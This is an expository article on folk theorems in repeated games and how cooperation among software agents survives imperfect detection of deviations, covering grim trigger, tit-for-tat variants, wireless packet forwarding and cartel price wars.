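# Folk theorems and cooperation among software agents when deviations are detected imperfectly

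## Repeated games, the folk theorem and what it assumes

A folk theorem is a result in game theory about players who meet repeatedly. If they care enough about the future, they can sustain almost any outcome that each of them prefers to punishment, because whoever departs from it can expect the others to retaliate. It is called a folk theorem because game theorists knew the basic result in the 1950s, before anyone had published it. Economists have since used it to study how rival firms keep prices high without a contract, and scholars of international politics have used it to study international agreements that no court enforces. It also applies to software agents, which are programs that choose their own actions. Such an agent may follow rules that a programmer wrote, follow rules it learned through reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), or use a language model to make its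 choices.

The simplest folk theorems assume that players see every departure from the agreed behaviour, but software agents often can't tell whether another agent has deviated. A message may get lost, a delivery may arrive late through nobody's fault, or a price cut may stay hidden in a private quote. A large body of later theoretical research starts from the error-free case and examines how much cooperation survives such errors.

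### A prisoner's dilemma, once and repeatedly

Suppose two agents, run by different firms, can each store a backup of the other's data. Storing the backup lowers an agent's payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 3. An agent cooperates by storing the backup and defects by deleting it, and each chooses without seeing the other's choice. The payoffs are as follows, with the row agent's payoff first.

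| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Defect | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Defecting raises an agent's payoff by 1 whatever the other does, so if they meet only once, both defect and get 0, although each would get 2 if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, which is a combination of strategies, one for each player, in which no player gains by changing only its own.

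In a repeated game, the agents play the same interaction, called the stage game, round after round. A strategy in the repeated game specifies an action after every possible history of play. To compare streams of payoffs, Ali (2011), in *Notes for Economics 200c*, uses the standard discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of the next round relative to the present one. A player who receives u₀, u₁, u₂ and so on has an average discounted payoff of (1 − δ)(u₀ + δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …). The factor 1 − δ is included for convenience, to put the average on the same scale as the stage-game payoffs, so a player who gets 2 in every round has an average of 2.

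Consider the strategy known as grim trigger. An agent that runs it cooperates until its counterpart defects, and from then on defects for ever. If both agents run it, each averages 2. An agent that defects instead gets 3 once and 0 in every later round, an average of 3(1 − δ). It therefore has no reason to defect if 2 ≥ 3(1 − δ), which is to say if

δ ≥ (3 − 2)/(3 − 0) = 1/3.

At δ = 0.2, defection would yield 2.4 against 2 for cooperation, so cooperation collapses. At δ = 0.5, defection would yield only 1.5. The same condition can be written in a form that is easier to use once errors are introduced. A player's continuation value is the average discounted payoff it expects from the next round onward. Defection adds 1 to today's payoff and lowers the continuation value from 2 to 0, so the threat deters defection when (1 − δ) × 1 ≤ δ × 2.

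Players must also be willing to carry out their threats. Nash equilibrium does not guarantee this, because it permits irrational behaviour after histories that the players never expect to reach. Game theorists therefore usually require subgame perfection, which means that the strategies must form a Nash equilibrium after every history, including those that only a deviation would produce. Grim trigger meets this requirement because, once both agents are defecting for ever, an agent that cooperates alone gets −1 instead of 0.

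Tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying the counterpart's last move, is not subgame perfect. With these payoffs it is a Nash equilibrium from δ = 1/3 upwards, as grim trigger is. But if one agent defects once, the victim retaliates, the offender retaliates in turn, and each agent's payoff alternates between 3 and −1, which averages about 1 a round for patient agents. If the victim cooperated instead of retaliating, both would go back to earning 2 a round. For any δ above 1/3 the victim does better by cooperating, so the threat to retaliate is not credible.

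Ali shows that a combination of strategies is subgame perfect exactly when no player can gain by departing from its strategy at any single history and returning to it afterwards. This avoids the endless task of checking every possible plan of deviation after every history, and it is why the calculation for grim trigger could stop at one defection.

### What the discount factor means for a program

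Ali says the discount factor δ can express a preference for having things sooner or be the probability that the game continues for another round. *Repeated Games*, a course chapter about firms bidding for successive projects, uses the second interpretation and gives the expected number of rounds as 1/(1 − δ). At the threshold of 1/3, that is 1.5 rounds, so cooperation needs very little repetition when every defection is detected.

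A software agent's discount factor δ is the product of two numbers. The first is the probability that it will meet the same counterpart again, with both sides still recognisably the same. An agent that draws a new trading partner from thousands each time has a δ close to 0 towards any one of them, however long it runs. The second is how much the agent's operator values the next round relative to this one, which depends on whether the operator needs revenue this quarter or can wait. If the counterpart returns with probability 0.9 and the operator values the next round at 0.95 of this one, δ is 0.855.

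The developer of a reinforcement-learning agent also chooses a value of δ for training. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) uses a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, for which the grim-trigger threshold is 1/2. He argues that an experimenter who reports defection at δ = 0.4 and cooperation at δ = 0.6 has measured that threshold and learnt nothing about the learning algorithm. The training value also need not match the real chance of meeting again. An agent trained with δ = 0.2 will undervalue future payoffs if it is deployed among partners who nearly always return.

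### From a threshold to a theorem

Patient agents can sustain outcomes other than mutual cooperation, and describing them requires two more definitions. Feasible payoffs are those the players can reach by mixing the stage game's outcomes, for example by taking turns. A player's minmax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can hold it to when it responds as well as possible to what they do. No equilibrium can give a player less than this, since the player could always secure it by responding well.

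The minmax payoff in the backup game is 0, because the worst an agent can do to its counterpart is defect, and the counterpart's best reply is to defect too. The feasible payoffs that give both agents more than 0 fill a four-sided region with corners at (0, 0), (8/3, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 8/3). Some of these payoffs are very unequal. Suppose one agent always stores the other's data, while the other deletes its copy in three rounds out of five. The shirker then averages 2.6 and its partner 0.2. If a shared random draw decides in which rounds the shirker deletes, and any other breach leads to permanent defection, this arrangement is an equilibrium whenever δ is at least 5/6. The exploited agent goes along with it because permanent defection would give it 0.

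Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, gave the first general result that covers such cases with discounting and simple strategies (a supergame is a game repeated without end). If the players discount the future little enough, they can sustain any feasible payoffs that are better for every player than some Nash equilibrium of the stage game. They play the agreed actions until someone deviates, then revert to that equilibrium permanently. Friedman claimed only that these strategies form a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, but they are also subgame perfect, because no player gains by departing alone from a stage-game equilibrium.

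In the backup game, Friedman's result covers the whole region because the stage-game equilibrium gives players their minmax payoff of 0. In many other games, players can be held to payoffs below those of the stage-game equilibrium. When two firms compete by setting quantities, for example, Friedman's threat cannot support an outcome in which one firm leads and the other, as follower, earns less than it would in that equilibrium. Such outcomes require harsher punishments, which often also hurt the players who carry them out.

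Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, worked out when players can rely on threats of punishment. Players who do not discount the future can sustain these threats by punishing anyone who fails to punish, then anyone who fails to punish that failure, and so on. This can fail when players discount. If punishing lowers the punisher's payoff more than the victim's, each level needs a longer punishment than the one below, and extending a punishment adds little to its severity when the distant future counts for little.

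Fudenberg and Maskin found a simpler strategy for two players. After any deviation, both players hold each other down to the minmax payoff for a fixed number of rounds and then return to the agreed play. If either deviates during the punishment, the count restarts, so refusing to punish only delays that return. Fudenberg and Maskin used this strategy to prove that two sufficiently patient players can sustain, in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, any feasible payoffs that give each player more than its minmax payoff.

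With three or more players, there may be no combination of actions that holds down every player's payoff at once. The players must then single out the deviator for punishment and afterwards reward those who lose by punishing. The theorem for this case also requires full dimensionality, which means that the set of feasible payoffs has as many dimensions as there are players. It must be possible to raise or lower one player's payoff without moving the others' in lockstep. Otherwise the players cannot reward the punishers without also rewarding the deviator.

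Fudenberg and Maskin use a three-player game with identical payoffs to show how the folk theorem can fail without the full-dimensionality condition. Each player chooses one of two actions, and all three receive 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. The minmax payoff is 0, because if two players choose differently, the third gets 0 whatever it does. But whatever the three do, even if they randomize, at least one of them can secure an expected payoff of at least 1/4 by changing its own choice. Let a be the lowest average payoff in any subgame-perfect equilibrium, and let δ be the discount factor. The player who can secure 1/4 now will still get at least a later, so a ≥ (1 − δ)/4 + δa, and therefore a ≥ 1/4. Payoffs between 0 and 1/4 thus cannot be sustained in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, however patient the players are. For a team of agents trained on one shared score, this failure is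 welcome because it rules out only bad outcomes.

The condition is stronger than necessary. Manea (2016), in *Repeated Games*, notes that Abreu, Dutta and Smith relaxed it in 1994 to require only that no two players have the same payoff function, where functions that differ only in scale or starting point count as the same.

All of this requires that the players never know which round is the last. If both agents know that the hundredth round is the final one, neither can be punished later for defecting in it, so both defect. Then nothing they do in round ninety-nine can affect round one hundred, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Fudenberg and Maskin also found that if there is even a small chance that a player is of a type that does not pursue the ordinary payoffs, long finite games allow approximately the same range of outcomes as endless ones,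 though which outcome arises depends on the type assumed.

### Which equilibrium?

A folk theorem describes which outcomes can be equilibria, but it doesn't predict what players will do, and permanent defection is always among the possibilities. Garrido-Merchán remarks that saying two learning agents "reached an equilibrium" of the repeated prisoner's dilemma conveys almost nothing, because it rules out so few outcomes. What matters is which equilibrium they reached, which game theorists call the problem of equilibrium selection.

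This is a practical problem for agents from different builders. Suppose one builder has written the shirking agent described above, which is designed to earn 2.6 and leave its partner 0.2, and another has written a grim trigger designed for mutual cooperation. Each program is half of an equilibrium, but the two equilibria are different. When the programs are paired, the first deletes a backup as planned, the second treats this as a breach, and both get 0 from then on. This happens without any observation error or bug in either program.

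Risk dominance is one proposed way to select between equilibria. It favours the strategy that does better on average when the counterpart is equally likely to play either one. Suppose an agent is choosing between grim trigger and permanent defection. Grim trigger earns 2 against itself and −(1 − δ) against permanent defection, while permanent defection earns 3(1 − δ) against grim trigger and 0 against itself. Grim trigger therefore does at least as well on average when δ is at least 1/2. When δ is between 1/3 and 1/2, cooperation is an equilibrium but is risky to aim for with a stranger.

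Laboratory experiments suggest that people may not learn to cooperate even where cooperation can be an equilibrium. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2007), Dal Bó and Fréchette found that as subjects gained experience in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, cooperation declined where it could not be an equilibrium, but did not always grow where it could. Risk dominance was not sufficient for it to grow either, though subjects did learn to cooperate once the payoff from cooperation and the weight of the future were high enough. Their later analysis of pooled data from many such experiments, *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2016), again found cooperation more likely where an equilibrium can support it. But *Facing the Grim Truth*, a study of people playing against robot opponents, notes that a significant share of subjects always defect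 even where grim trigger could be an equilibrium. Unlike people, who adjust during a session, a program with fixed rules does not adapt, so a mismatch between two builders' programs lasts until one of them changes the code.

Communication before play may help players cooperate. Andres (2024), in *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication*, derives a critical discount factor for players who can communicate before they choose their strategies. It differs from the thresholds given by subgame perfection and risk dominance, and he finds it useful for predicting cooperation in the laboratory. Communication after a defection can make cooperation harder to sustain. Under grim trigger, punishment hurts both sides, so both would gain by agreeing to ignore the defection, and an agent that expects such an agreement has less to fear from defecting. Farrell and Maskin (1989),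 in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, show that in many games the possibility of renegotiation strictly limits the cooperation that players can sustain. Both effects apply to agents that can exchange messages at any time.

### The assumptions

The theorems of Friedman and of Fudenberg and Maskin depend on the following assumptions, each of which is doubtful for at least some software agents.

- Players see every deviation, and nothing else looks like one. Under grim trigger a single false alarm, meaning a signal of deviation when nobody deviated, would end cooperation for good.
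- Everyone sees the same thing. The players have to start a punishment together and stop it together, which is hard if each keeps its own log and the logs disagree.
- Players are patient relative to the information they get. Wolitzky (2024), in *Topics in Repeated Games*, points out that the folk theorem keeps the quality of monitoring fixed while δ goes to 1. Two programs that interact a thousand times as often have a higher δ from one round to the next, but they may also learn much less in each round.
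- Strategies may be arbitrarily complex. After only ten rounds of the backup game there are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, possible histories, and a strategy may treat each of them differently. Real programs have limited memory. Garrido-Merchán observes that an agent with no memory at all can sustain only the stage-game equilibrium, whereas one bit is enough for grim trigger.
- Players optimise. In an equilibrium each strategy is a best reply to the others, but a learning agent may stop well short of one, and a language model may choose a plausible move without comparing payoffs at all.

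## Trigger strategies when the detector makes mistakes

Suppose the two agents in the backup game can't inspect each other's storage. After every round, a monitoring service tests both copies and posts one result, pass or fail, which both agents see. The result doesn't identify which copy failed. The agents base their punishments on fail results, called alarms. If both agents stored their copies, a false alarm still occurs with probability p, perhaps because a connection timed out. If one agent deleted its copy, an alarm occurs with probability q, and the service misses the deviation with probability 1 − q. The examples below use p = 0.05 and q = 0.95. The likelihood ratio L = q/p is then 19, which means an alarm is 19 times as likely after a deviation as without one.

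An agent needs the service because its payoff in a single round usually doesn't reveal what its counterpart did. The payoffs in the table are averages. If they were the exact amounts received each round, an agent that got −1 instead of 2 would know what its counterpart had done. *Lectures 5—6* (Wolitzky, 2024) uses the same payoffs with a shared two-valued signal and also treats them as averages. This interpretation suits backups, because a copy is worth a great deal on the rare occasion when its owner loses the original, which averages out to 3 a round. In most rounds the owner learns nothing.

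A false alarm can come from an observation error or an action error. In an observation error, the agent did what it chose to do, but someone saw it wrongly. In an action error, the agent chose to store the copy, but the copy was lost, for example because the disk was full. Au and Nau (2006), in *Is it Accidental or Intentional?*, study action errors in programs that play the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and define the noise level as the probability that a move comes out as the opposite of the one intended. The two kinds of error are sometimes interchangeable. For models in which agents base their choices on each other's reputations, *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (2025) applies results for one kind of error to the other by rescaling the benefits and costs of cooperation. The difference also hardly matters when two agents share an alarm, because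 both see the same result and react to it in the same way, but it matters a great deal when agents react to each other's last move.

### Grim trigger with a faulty alarm

Let both agents run grim trigger, with the alarm taking the place of an observed defection. Call their average discounted payoff v. They get 2 in the current round, and with probability 1 − p no alarm follows and they go on as before. Therefore v = 2(1 − δ) + δ(1 − p)v, which gives

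v = 2(1 − δ)/(1 − δ(1 − p)).

An agent that deletes its copy gains 1 today and raises the probability of an alarm from p to q, and an alarm costs it the whole of v. It has no reason to defect if (1 − δ) × 1 ≤ δ(q − p)v. Substituting for v turns this into

δ ≥ 1/(1 + 2q − 3p),

or about 0.364 in the example. A perfect alarm would give 1/3, as before, so the errors have barely changed whether grim trigger is an equilibrium. What they have changed is how much it is worth. The payoff is about 1.38 at δ = 0.9, 0.34 at δ = 0.99 and 0.04 at δ = 0.999.

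More patience makes the agents worse off because a false alarm arrives after 20 rounds on average, however patient they are. If δ is the chance that play continues after each round, agents with δ = 0.9 expect to meet for 10 rounds and cooperate in 6.9 of them. With δ = 0.99 they expect to cooperate in 16.8 of 100 rounds, and with δ = 0.999 in only 19.6 of 1,000. The expected number of cooperative rounds rises with patience but never exceeds 20, so their share of all rounds falls toward zero.

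The punishment is also far harsher than it needs to be. At δ = 0.99, a single deletion gains the agent 1 but lowers its expected future payoffs by about 30. Axelrod (2000), in *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory*, makes a similar criticism of grim trigger, based on his computer tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Grim trigger came 7th of 14 entries in the first round and 52nd of 62 in the second, where it did worst of the 39 entries that were never the first to defect. It did poorly because some rivals defected occasionally to see what they could get away with. Grim trigger could not announce its threat beforehand, and it never cooperated with those rivals again. Axelrod adds that a little noise can set off the punishment just as a little exploration can.

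### How severe the punishment should be

The obvious fix is a shorter punishment. Suppose that after an alarm both agents defect for one round, ignore whatever the service posts about that round, and then cooperate again. Each agent now loses only one round of cooperation per alarm, and its payoff is 2/(1 + δp), or about 1.906 at δ = 0.99. This is an equilibrium if δ ≥ 1/(2q − 3p), or about 0.571. The agents need more patience than under grim trigger because the punishment is milder. In Green and Porter's theory of price wars, firms similarly respond to a suspiciously low market price with a limited period of competition.

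Even one round of punishment is more than enough here. At δ = 0.99, an agent that deletes its copy gains 1 and loses about 1.7 in expectation, so the agents can ignore some alarms and still deter deletion. After each alarm, they can hold a lottery, defecting for one round with probability 0.577 and otherwise continuing to cooperate. At that probability, the expected loss from a deletion equals the gain, and the payoff rises to about 1.944. Both agents have to see the same draw, or one would punish while the other cooperated. The draw also has to come after they have moved. If two programs computed it from the round number, each could work out in advance which alarms would go unpunished and would delete its copy in those rounds.

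| Response to an alarm (δ = 0.99) | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Defect for ever | 0.34 |
| Defect for ten rounds | 1.36 |
| Defect for one round | 1.906 |
| Defect for one round with probability 0.577 | 1.944 |
| Do nothing | 0 |

The last row is 0 because agents that face no punishment both delete their copies.

No cleverer punishment of this type can do better than 1.944. To see why, let g be the gain from deviating for one round, here 1, and let c be what an alarm costs each agent in future payoffs, measured in units of one round's payoff. A deviation raises the probability of paying c by q − p, so the threat deters only if (q − p)c ≥ g. Agents that never deviate still pay c with probability p in every round, so they average at most 2 − pc. The smallest cost that deters is c = g/(q − p), and putting this into 2 − pc gives a ceiling of

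2 − pg/(q − p) = 2 − g/(L − 1).

With L = 19 this is 2 − 1/18, or 1.944. Wolitzky derives the same value from tolerant grim trigger, a lottery over permanent punishment. At δ = 0.99, agents using it would stop cooperating for good after about one alarm in 173, and their average payoff would be exactly the same as with the one-round lottery. The form of the punishment doesn't affect this average as long as the expected loss is just large enough to deter deviation. Wolitzky proves the ceiling for equilibria in which both players always take the same action, so every punishment hurts both. Shifting payoff from the offender to the victim would waste less, but the agents would have to know which of them had deviated.

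The ceiling does not depend on the discount factor δ, because more patient agents can punish less often but each punishment hurts them proportionately more, and the two effects cancel. Patience determines only whether cooperation is possible. For agents that meet often enough, a low false-alarm rate matters more than a high detection rate. Consider a service that misses nine deletions in ten (q = 0.1) but raises a false alarm only once in a thousand rounds (p = 0.001). Its likelihood ratio L is 100, so the ceiling is 1.99, higher than with the service that catches 95% of deletions, although δ must now be at least 0.835. If L is 1.5 or less, the ceiling is zero or below, so no threat of this kind can sustain cooperation, however patient the agents are.

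This analysis assumes that every round is alike, with p and q fixed. Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, point out that lowering the interest rate and shortening the rounds are equivalent when players observe everything, but not when monitoring is imperfect.

In these equilibria neither agent ever deviates, so every alarm is false, and both agents can work this out. They must still punish after an alarm, because alarms that they never act on would not deter deviation. Neither agent gains by being the only one to refuse to punish, but the prospect of renegotiation would weaken the threat, as it does when every defection is seen. Cooperation therefore requires some punishment of innocent agents, which takes up about one round in 36 in the best case.

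The lottery with probability 0.577 gives the best payoff but leaves no margin for error. If the service detects only 90% of deletions instead of 95%, agents gain by defecting and cooperation breaks down. Punishing every alarm for one full round lowers the payoff by only another 0.04 per round, and it still deters defection if the service detects as few as 59% of deletions. A designer who has to estimate p and q from a few months of logs should probably accept that small loss, since punishing too leniently can lose almost all the benefit of cooperation.

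### Tit-for-tat and the long feud

Many simple programs have no shared alarm and instead respond to the counterpart's last move. The simplest such rule is tit-for-tat. Without errors, two agents that run it cooperate forever. Now suppose that each agent plays the opposite of its intended move with a small probability ε, independently of the other agent. The pair then moves between four states, CC, CD, DC and DD, where C means cooperate and D means defect.

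| Last round | Next round, no error | Next round, one agent errs |
|---|---|---|
| C, C | C, C | C, D or D, C |
| C, D | D, C | C, C or D, D |
| D, C | C, D | C, C or D, D |
| D, D | D, D | C, D or D, C |

One error moves the agents from mutual cooperation to taking turns defecting. The next error ends this alternation and is equally likely to lead to mutual cooperation or mutual defection. An error during mutual defection starts the alternation again. In the long run, the agents spend a quarter of their rounds in each of the four combinations of moves, so each averages (2 − 1 + 3 + 0)/4 = 1, the same as if both chose their moves by tossing coins.

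The size of ε affects how long the pair takes to reach this long-run average, but not the average itself. With ε = 0.01 the first error comes after about 50 rounds, and with ε = 0.0001 after about 5,000. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, likewise finds that tit-for-tat performs drastically worse even at arbitrarily low levels of noise. Agents that don't expect to meet for long lose less from errors. With ε = 0.01, two tit-for-tat agents average 1.83 at δ = 0.9, but only 1.33 at δ = 0.99.

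Accounts of tit-for-tat sometimes put the damage higher. *Inferring Strategies from Observations in Long Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Experiments* (2022) describes it as dissolving into mutual defection when players make execution errors. Whether that is right depends on the direction of the errors. If an intended defection sometimes comes out as cooperation, errors end feuds as well as start them, and the average is 1. But many real faults go only one way. A full disk can prevent an agent from storing a copy, but no fault will make it store one by accident. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* also assumes that action errors are one-way. Under this assumption, two tit-for-tat agents cannot leave mutual defection once they reach it, so their long-run average is 0.

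### Rules that recover

The simplest way to make tit-for-tat more tolerant is tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after the counterpart defects twice in a row. Isolated errors then go unpunished, but a counterpart that knows the rule can defect every other round without triggering retaliation and average a payoff of 2.5. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) describes this as a dilemma between generosity and exploitability, and says generous tit-for-tat avoids it by forgiving at random.

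Generous tit-for-tat cooperates after cooperation, and after a defection it still cooperates with some probability f. With f = 1/3, a single error leads to two further defections on average before the pair returns to cooperation. A counterpart that defects once gains 1, then loses 3 in the next round with probability 1 − f. Ignoring the small effect of errors, defecting therefore doesn't benefit it while f is below 1 − 1/(3δ), which is close to 2/3 for very patient agents. This supports Molander's conclusion that some unconditional generosity repairs tit-for-tat without exposing the player to exploitation.

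Below the limit, however, generous tit-for-tat is not a best reply to itself, because its counterpart would do better by never retaliating. At the limit, the counterpart is indifferent between cooperating and defecting, whatever has happened before. Theorists later used this property to build belief-free equilibria for players who each see something different.

Contrite tit-for-tat tracks whether each agent is in good or bad standing. An agent falls into bad standing if it defects without provocation, and it returns to good standing by cooperating. It defects only when its own standing is good and its counterpart's is bad. Suppose agent A fails to store a copy because of a fault. A is now in bad standing, so in the next round B retaliates while A cooperates. B keeps its good standing because A provoked it, and A regains its own by cooperating, so both cooperate again after a single retaliation.

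The repair depends on A knowing that it slipped. If instead A did store the copy and B misread the log, B retaliates. A has no record of any offence, so it classes B's defection as unprovoked and retaliates in turn. If the agents make only private observation errors, neither ever has a reason to place itself in bad standing, so the rule becomes plain tit-for-tat, with the same long-run average of 1. *The logic of contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) reports that, against players who also use it, contrite tit-for-tat is much better than tit-for-tat at overcoming errors in implementation, but that it is vulnerable to errors in perception. A shared record would help even if it were sometimes wrong, because A could then accept a retaliation that it had done nothing to deserve.

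Under win-stay lose-shift, also known as Pavlov, an agent repeats its last move if that move earned 2 or 3 and switches if it earned −1 or 0. It therefore cooperates only when both agents made the same move in the last round, and it doesn't matter which of them defected. If A defects by mistake, A earns 3 and keeps defecting, while B earns −1 and switches to defection. Both then earn 0 and switch back to cooperation. If B instead misreads A's move as a defection, B defects in the next round, and the same sequence then restores cooperation.

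The next table gives long-run averages for two agents that follow the same rule, with an error rate of 1% per agent per round in either direction.

| Rule | Action errors only | Private observation errors only |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, f = 1/3 | 1.94 | 1.96 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | 1.96 | 1.00 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 1.94 | 1.94 |

With these payoffs, win-stay lose-shift is also a subgame-perfect equilibrium when δ is at least 1/2 and errors are very rare. It also exploits agents that never retaliate, because after one accidental defection against such an agent it earns 3 and keeps defecting. Nowak and Sigmund (1993), in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift*, ran evolutionary simulations of mixed populations of probabilistic strategies, with mutation and selection, and reported its success as unexpected. The strategy does badly against permanent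 defectors because it cooperates with them every second round, losing an average of 0.5 a round while the defector earns 1.5.

A rule's performance against its own copy is a poor guide to how it will do against strangers, so tournaments are more informative. In a noisy computer tournament held by Bendor, Kramer and Stout (1991), tit-for-tat performed rather poorly, and strategies that cooperated more than their partners did were quite effective. Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, used tournaments, simulations and theory to compare generosity, contrition and Pavlov under action errors. They found generous tit-for-tat highly effective when the other players had not adapted to noise. When the others had adapted, contrite tit-for-tat was even better at restoring cooperation quickly. Researchers have since held noisy tournaments for strategies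 written by language models.

Contrite tit-for-tat corrects only the errors of the agent using it, whereas generous tit-for-tat can also correct the other side's. Suppose a contrite agent plays a plain tit-for-tat agent. If the contrite agent defects by mistake, it accepts one retaliation and cooperation resumes. If the plain agent defects by mistake, the contrite agent retaliates, the plain agent copies that retaliation, and the two continue to retaliate in turn. A developer who writes both programs and can give them a shared log would do well to choose contrition. Generosity looks safer for dealing with programs of unknown origin.

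Forgiveness can be deterministic. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* constructs a deterministic rule that corrects errors and is secure against repeated exploitation. The main results assume that players make action errors but know their payoffs exactly, and the paper treats perception errors separately.

### Packet forwarding in wireless networks

Engineers met these problems in wireless networks without central equipment, where the devices (nodes) pass on each other's data. Forwarding a neighbour's packet uses battery power and brings the node no direct benefit, so every node has an incentive to send its own packets and drop everyone else's. This is close to the backup game, and engineers proposed the same remedy of making each node's service depend on its past behaviour.

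A node in a wireless network can check whether a neighbour forwards a packet by listening for the neighbour's transmission to the next node. If a third device transmits at the same moment, the listening node hears only interference and counts the packet as dropped, even though the neighbour forwarded it correctly. Such collisions make honest nodes look selfish. *Performance Analysis of Reputation-based Mechanisms for Multi-hop Wireless Networks* (Milan, Jaramillo and Srikant, 2006) analyses this problem for mechanisms in which nodes punish misbehaving neighbours, tit-for-tat fashion, by dropping a fraction of their packets.

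Detection errors can compound quickly when nodes copy each other's behavior. Suppose collisions hide 10% of all transmissions, and each of two nodes forwards the share of packets it believes the other forwarded in the last round. Both begin by forwarding everything. Each hears 90%, so each forwards 90% in the next round, then 81%, then 73%. After ten rounds they forward 35% of each other's packets and after twenty rounds 12%, although neither tried to cheat. Interference never makes a dropped packet sound like a forwarded one, so errors never push the forwarding rate back up.

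The nodes could allow for collisions by scaling up the forwarding rate they hear, but they would need to know the collision rate, which changes with traffic and location. If they correct for 10% when the true rate is 12%, forwarding still decays, but more slowly, falling to about a third after fifty rounds. If they correct for 12% when the true rate is 10%, a selfish node can drop about 2% of the packets without consequence.

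Some designs allow for error by delaying punishment. The survey *Applications of Repeated Games in Wireless Networks* (2015) describes a scheme based on generous tit-for-tat in which the other nodes keep cooperating with an apparent defector for a fixed number of stages while monitoring it. If they then exclude it, it can rejoin by forwarding packets for others until its expected cooperation passes a threshold.

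Jaramillo and Srikant used contrition instead in DARWIN (Distributed and Adaptive Reputation mechanism for Wireless Ad-hoc Networks, 2007). Contrite tit-for-tat should fail here, since collisions cause observation errors and a node that has forwarded every packet doesn't know that its neighbours perceived a defection. DARWIN therefore has neighbours tell each other what they perceived, so a node wrongly taken for selfish can learn of the mistake and accept a proportionate punishment without retaliating. Jaramillo and Srikant proved that the mechanism can achieve full cooperation with imperfect measurements and that it resists collusion, and they also ran simulations.

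Nodes can also exploit the exchange of reports by lying, because the mechanism relies on honest reporting. Buchegger and Le Boudec, in *A Robust Reputation System for P2P and Mobile Ad-hoc Networks*, warn that false accusations and false praise can trick reputation systems, and that nodes which trust only their own observations discard useful information. In their system, each node therefore keeps a reputation rating and a trust rating for every other node that matters to it. The 2015 survey describes a related problem in a packet-forwarding game where nodes had no incentive to report their private information honestly. A scheme called CAMP tries to create that incentive by making truthful reporting of forwarding costs the cooperative move in a repeated game.

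## Shared evidence and the question of who deviated

The nodes in DARWIN exchange reports, which brings them closer to having a common record. Much of the theory of imperfect detection assumes that agents already have one. Under public monitoring, all players see the same signal about past play, though the signal may be wrong and each player also knows its own action. A common record lets agents start and stop a punishment together, but if it doesn't show which of them deviated, they can only punish everyone.

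### Price wars without cheating

Members of a cartel keep the price high by restricting output, and each can profit by secretly selling more than its share. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models firms that see the market price but not each other's output. The price depends on total output and on a random demand shock, so a low price may mean that a firm overproduced or that demand fell.

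The firms agree on a trigger price. While the market price stays above it, each firm produces its restricted share. Once the price falls below it, they all produce the larger quantities of the stage-game equilibrium for a fixed number of rounds, regardless of the price, and then return to restricted output. They can't single out a suspect, because they sell identical goods at one price and choose only quantities.

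Let π be a firm's expected profit in a normal round, π₀ its profit in a price-war round, F the probability that the price falls below the trigger in a normal round, and T − 1 the length of a price war. The firm's total discounted profit is

π₀/(1 − δ) + (π − π₀)/(1 − δ + (δ − δᵀ)F).

The first term is what the firm would earn if all firms always competed. The second is the premium from collusion, which shrinks as price wars become longer or more frequent. A firm that produces slightly more than its share raises its own π but also raises F. In equilibrium these two effects must balance for every firm, so the cartel may be unable to hold output at the monopoly level. Green and Porter cite earlier work by Porter, in which the best cartel of this kind gives up some profit in normal times to make price wars rarer or shorter.

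As in the backup game, every alarm is false, since a low price only ever reflects weak demand, but the firms must act on it anyway. In Green and Porter's numerical example, firms see the price weekly, the price has a 0.025 chance each week of falling below the trigger, and price wars last ten weeks. Cooperation then lasts 40 weeks on average, so the firms spend a fifth of their time in price wars. These figures are close to Porter's estimates for American railways that carried freight in the 1880s.

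In this model, recurring price wars are part of how a stable cartel works, although economists had often taken them as a sign that attempts to collude kept failing. Someone who audits software agents could make the same mistake, since bursts of mutual defection in a log can occur when a cooperative arrangement is working as intended.

### Today's payoff plus a promise

Green and Porter studied one form of punishment. In work published in 1986 and 1990, Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti showed how to find out whether another would do better by searching over payoffs instead of every possible strategy. Their method applies to perfect public equilibria, in which players act only on the shared signals and no player can gain by changing its strategy after any sequence of signals. Wolitzky notes that strategies using only the shared signals can reproduce the outcome of any equilibrium in which players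 don't randomise, so the restriction excludes none of those outcomes.

For two agents, the method works as follows.

1. Choose a set of payoff pairs to test.
2. For each pair in the set, look for actions to take today and a promised pair for each possible signal, where every promise also comes from the set. Today's payoffs, weighted by 1 − δ, and the expected promises, weighted by δ, must add up to the pair.
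3. Check that neither agent gains by choosing another action today, given those promises.
4. If every pair passes, they are all equilibrium payoffs.

The last step follows because each promise belongs to the set, so it too can be split into an action and further promises. Repeating this split gives a complete strategy. The set must be bounded, or the agents could postpone a payoff forever by promising larger and larger amounts.

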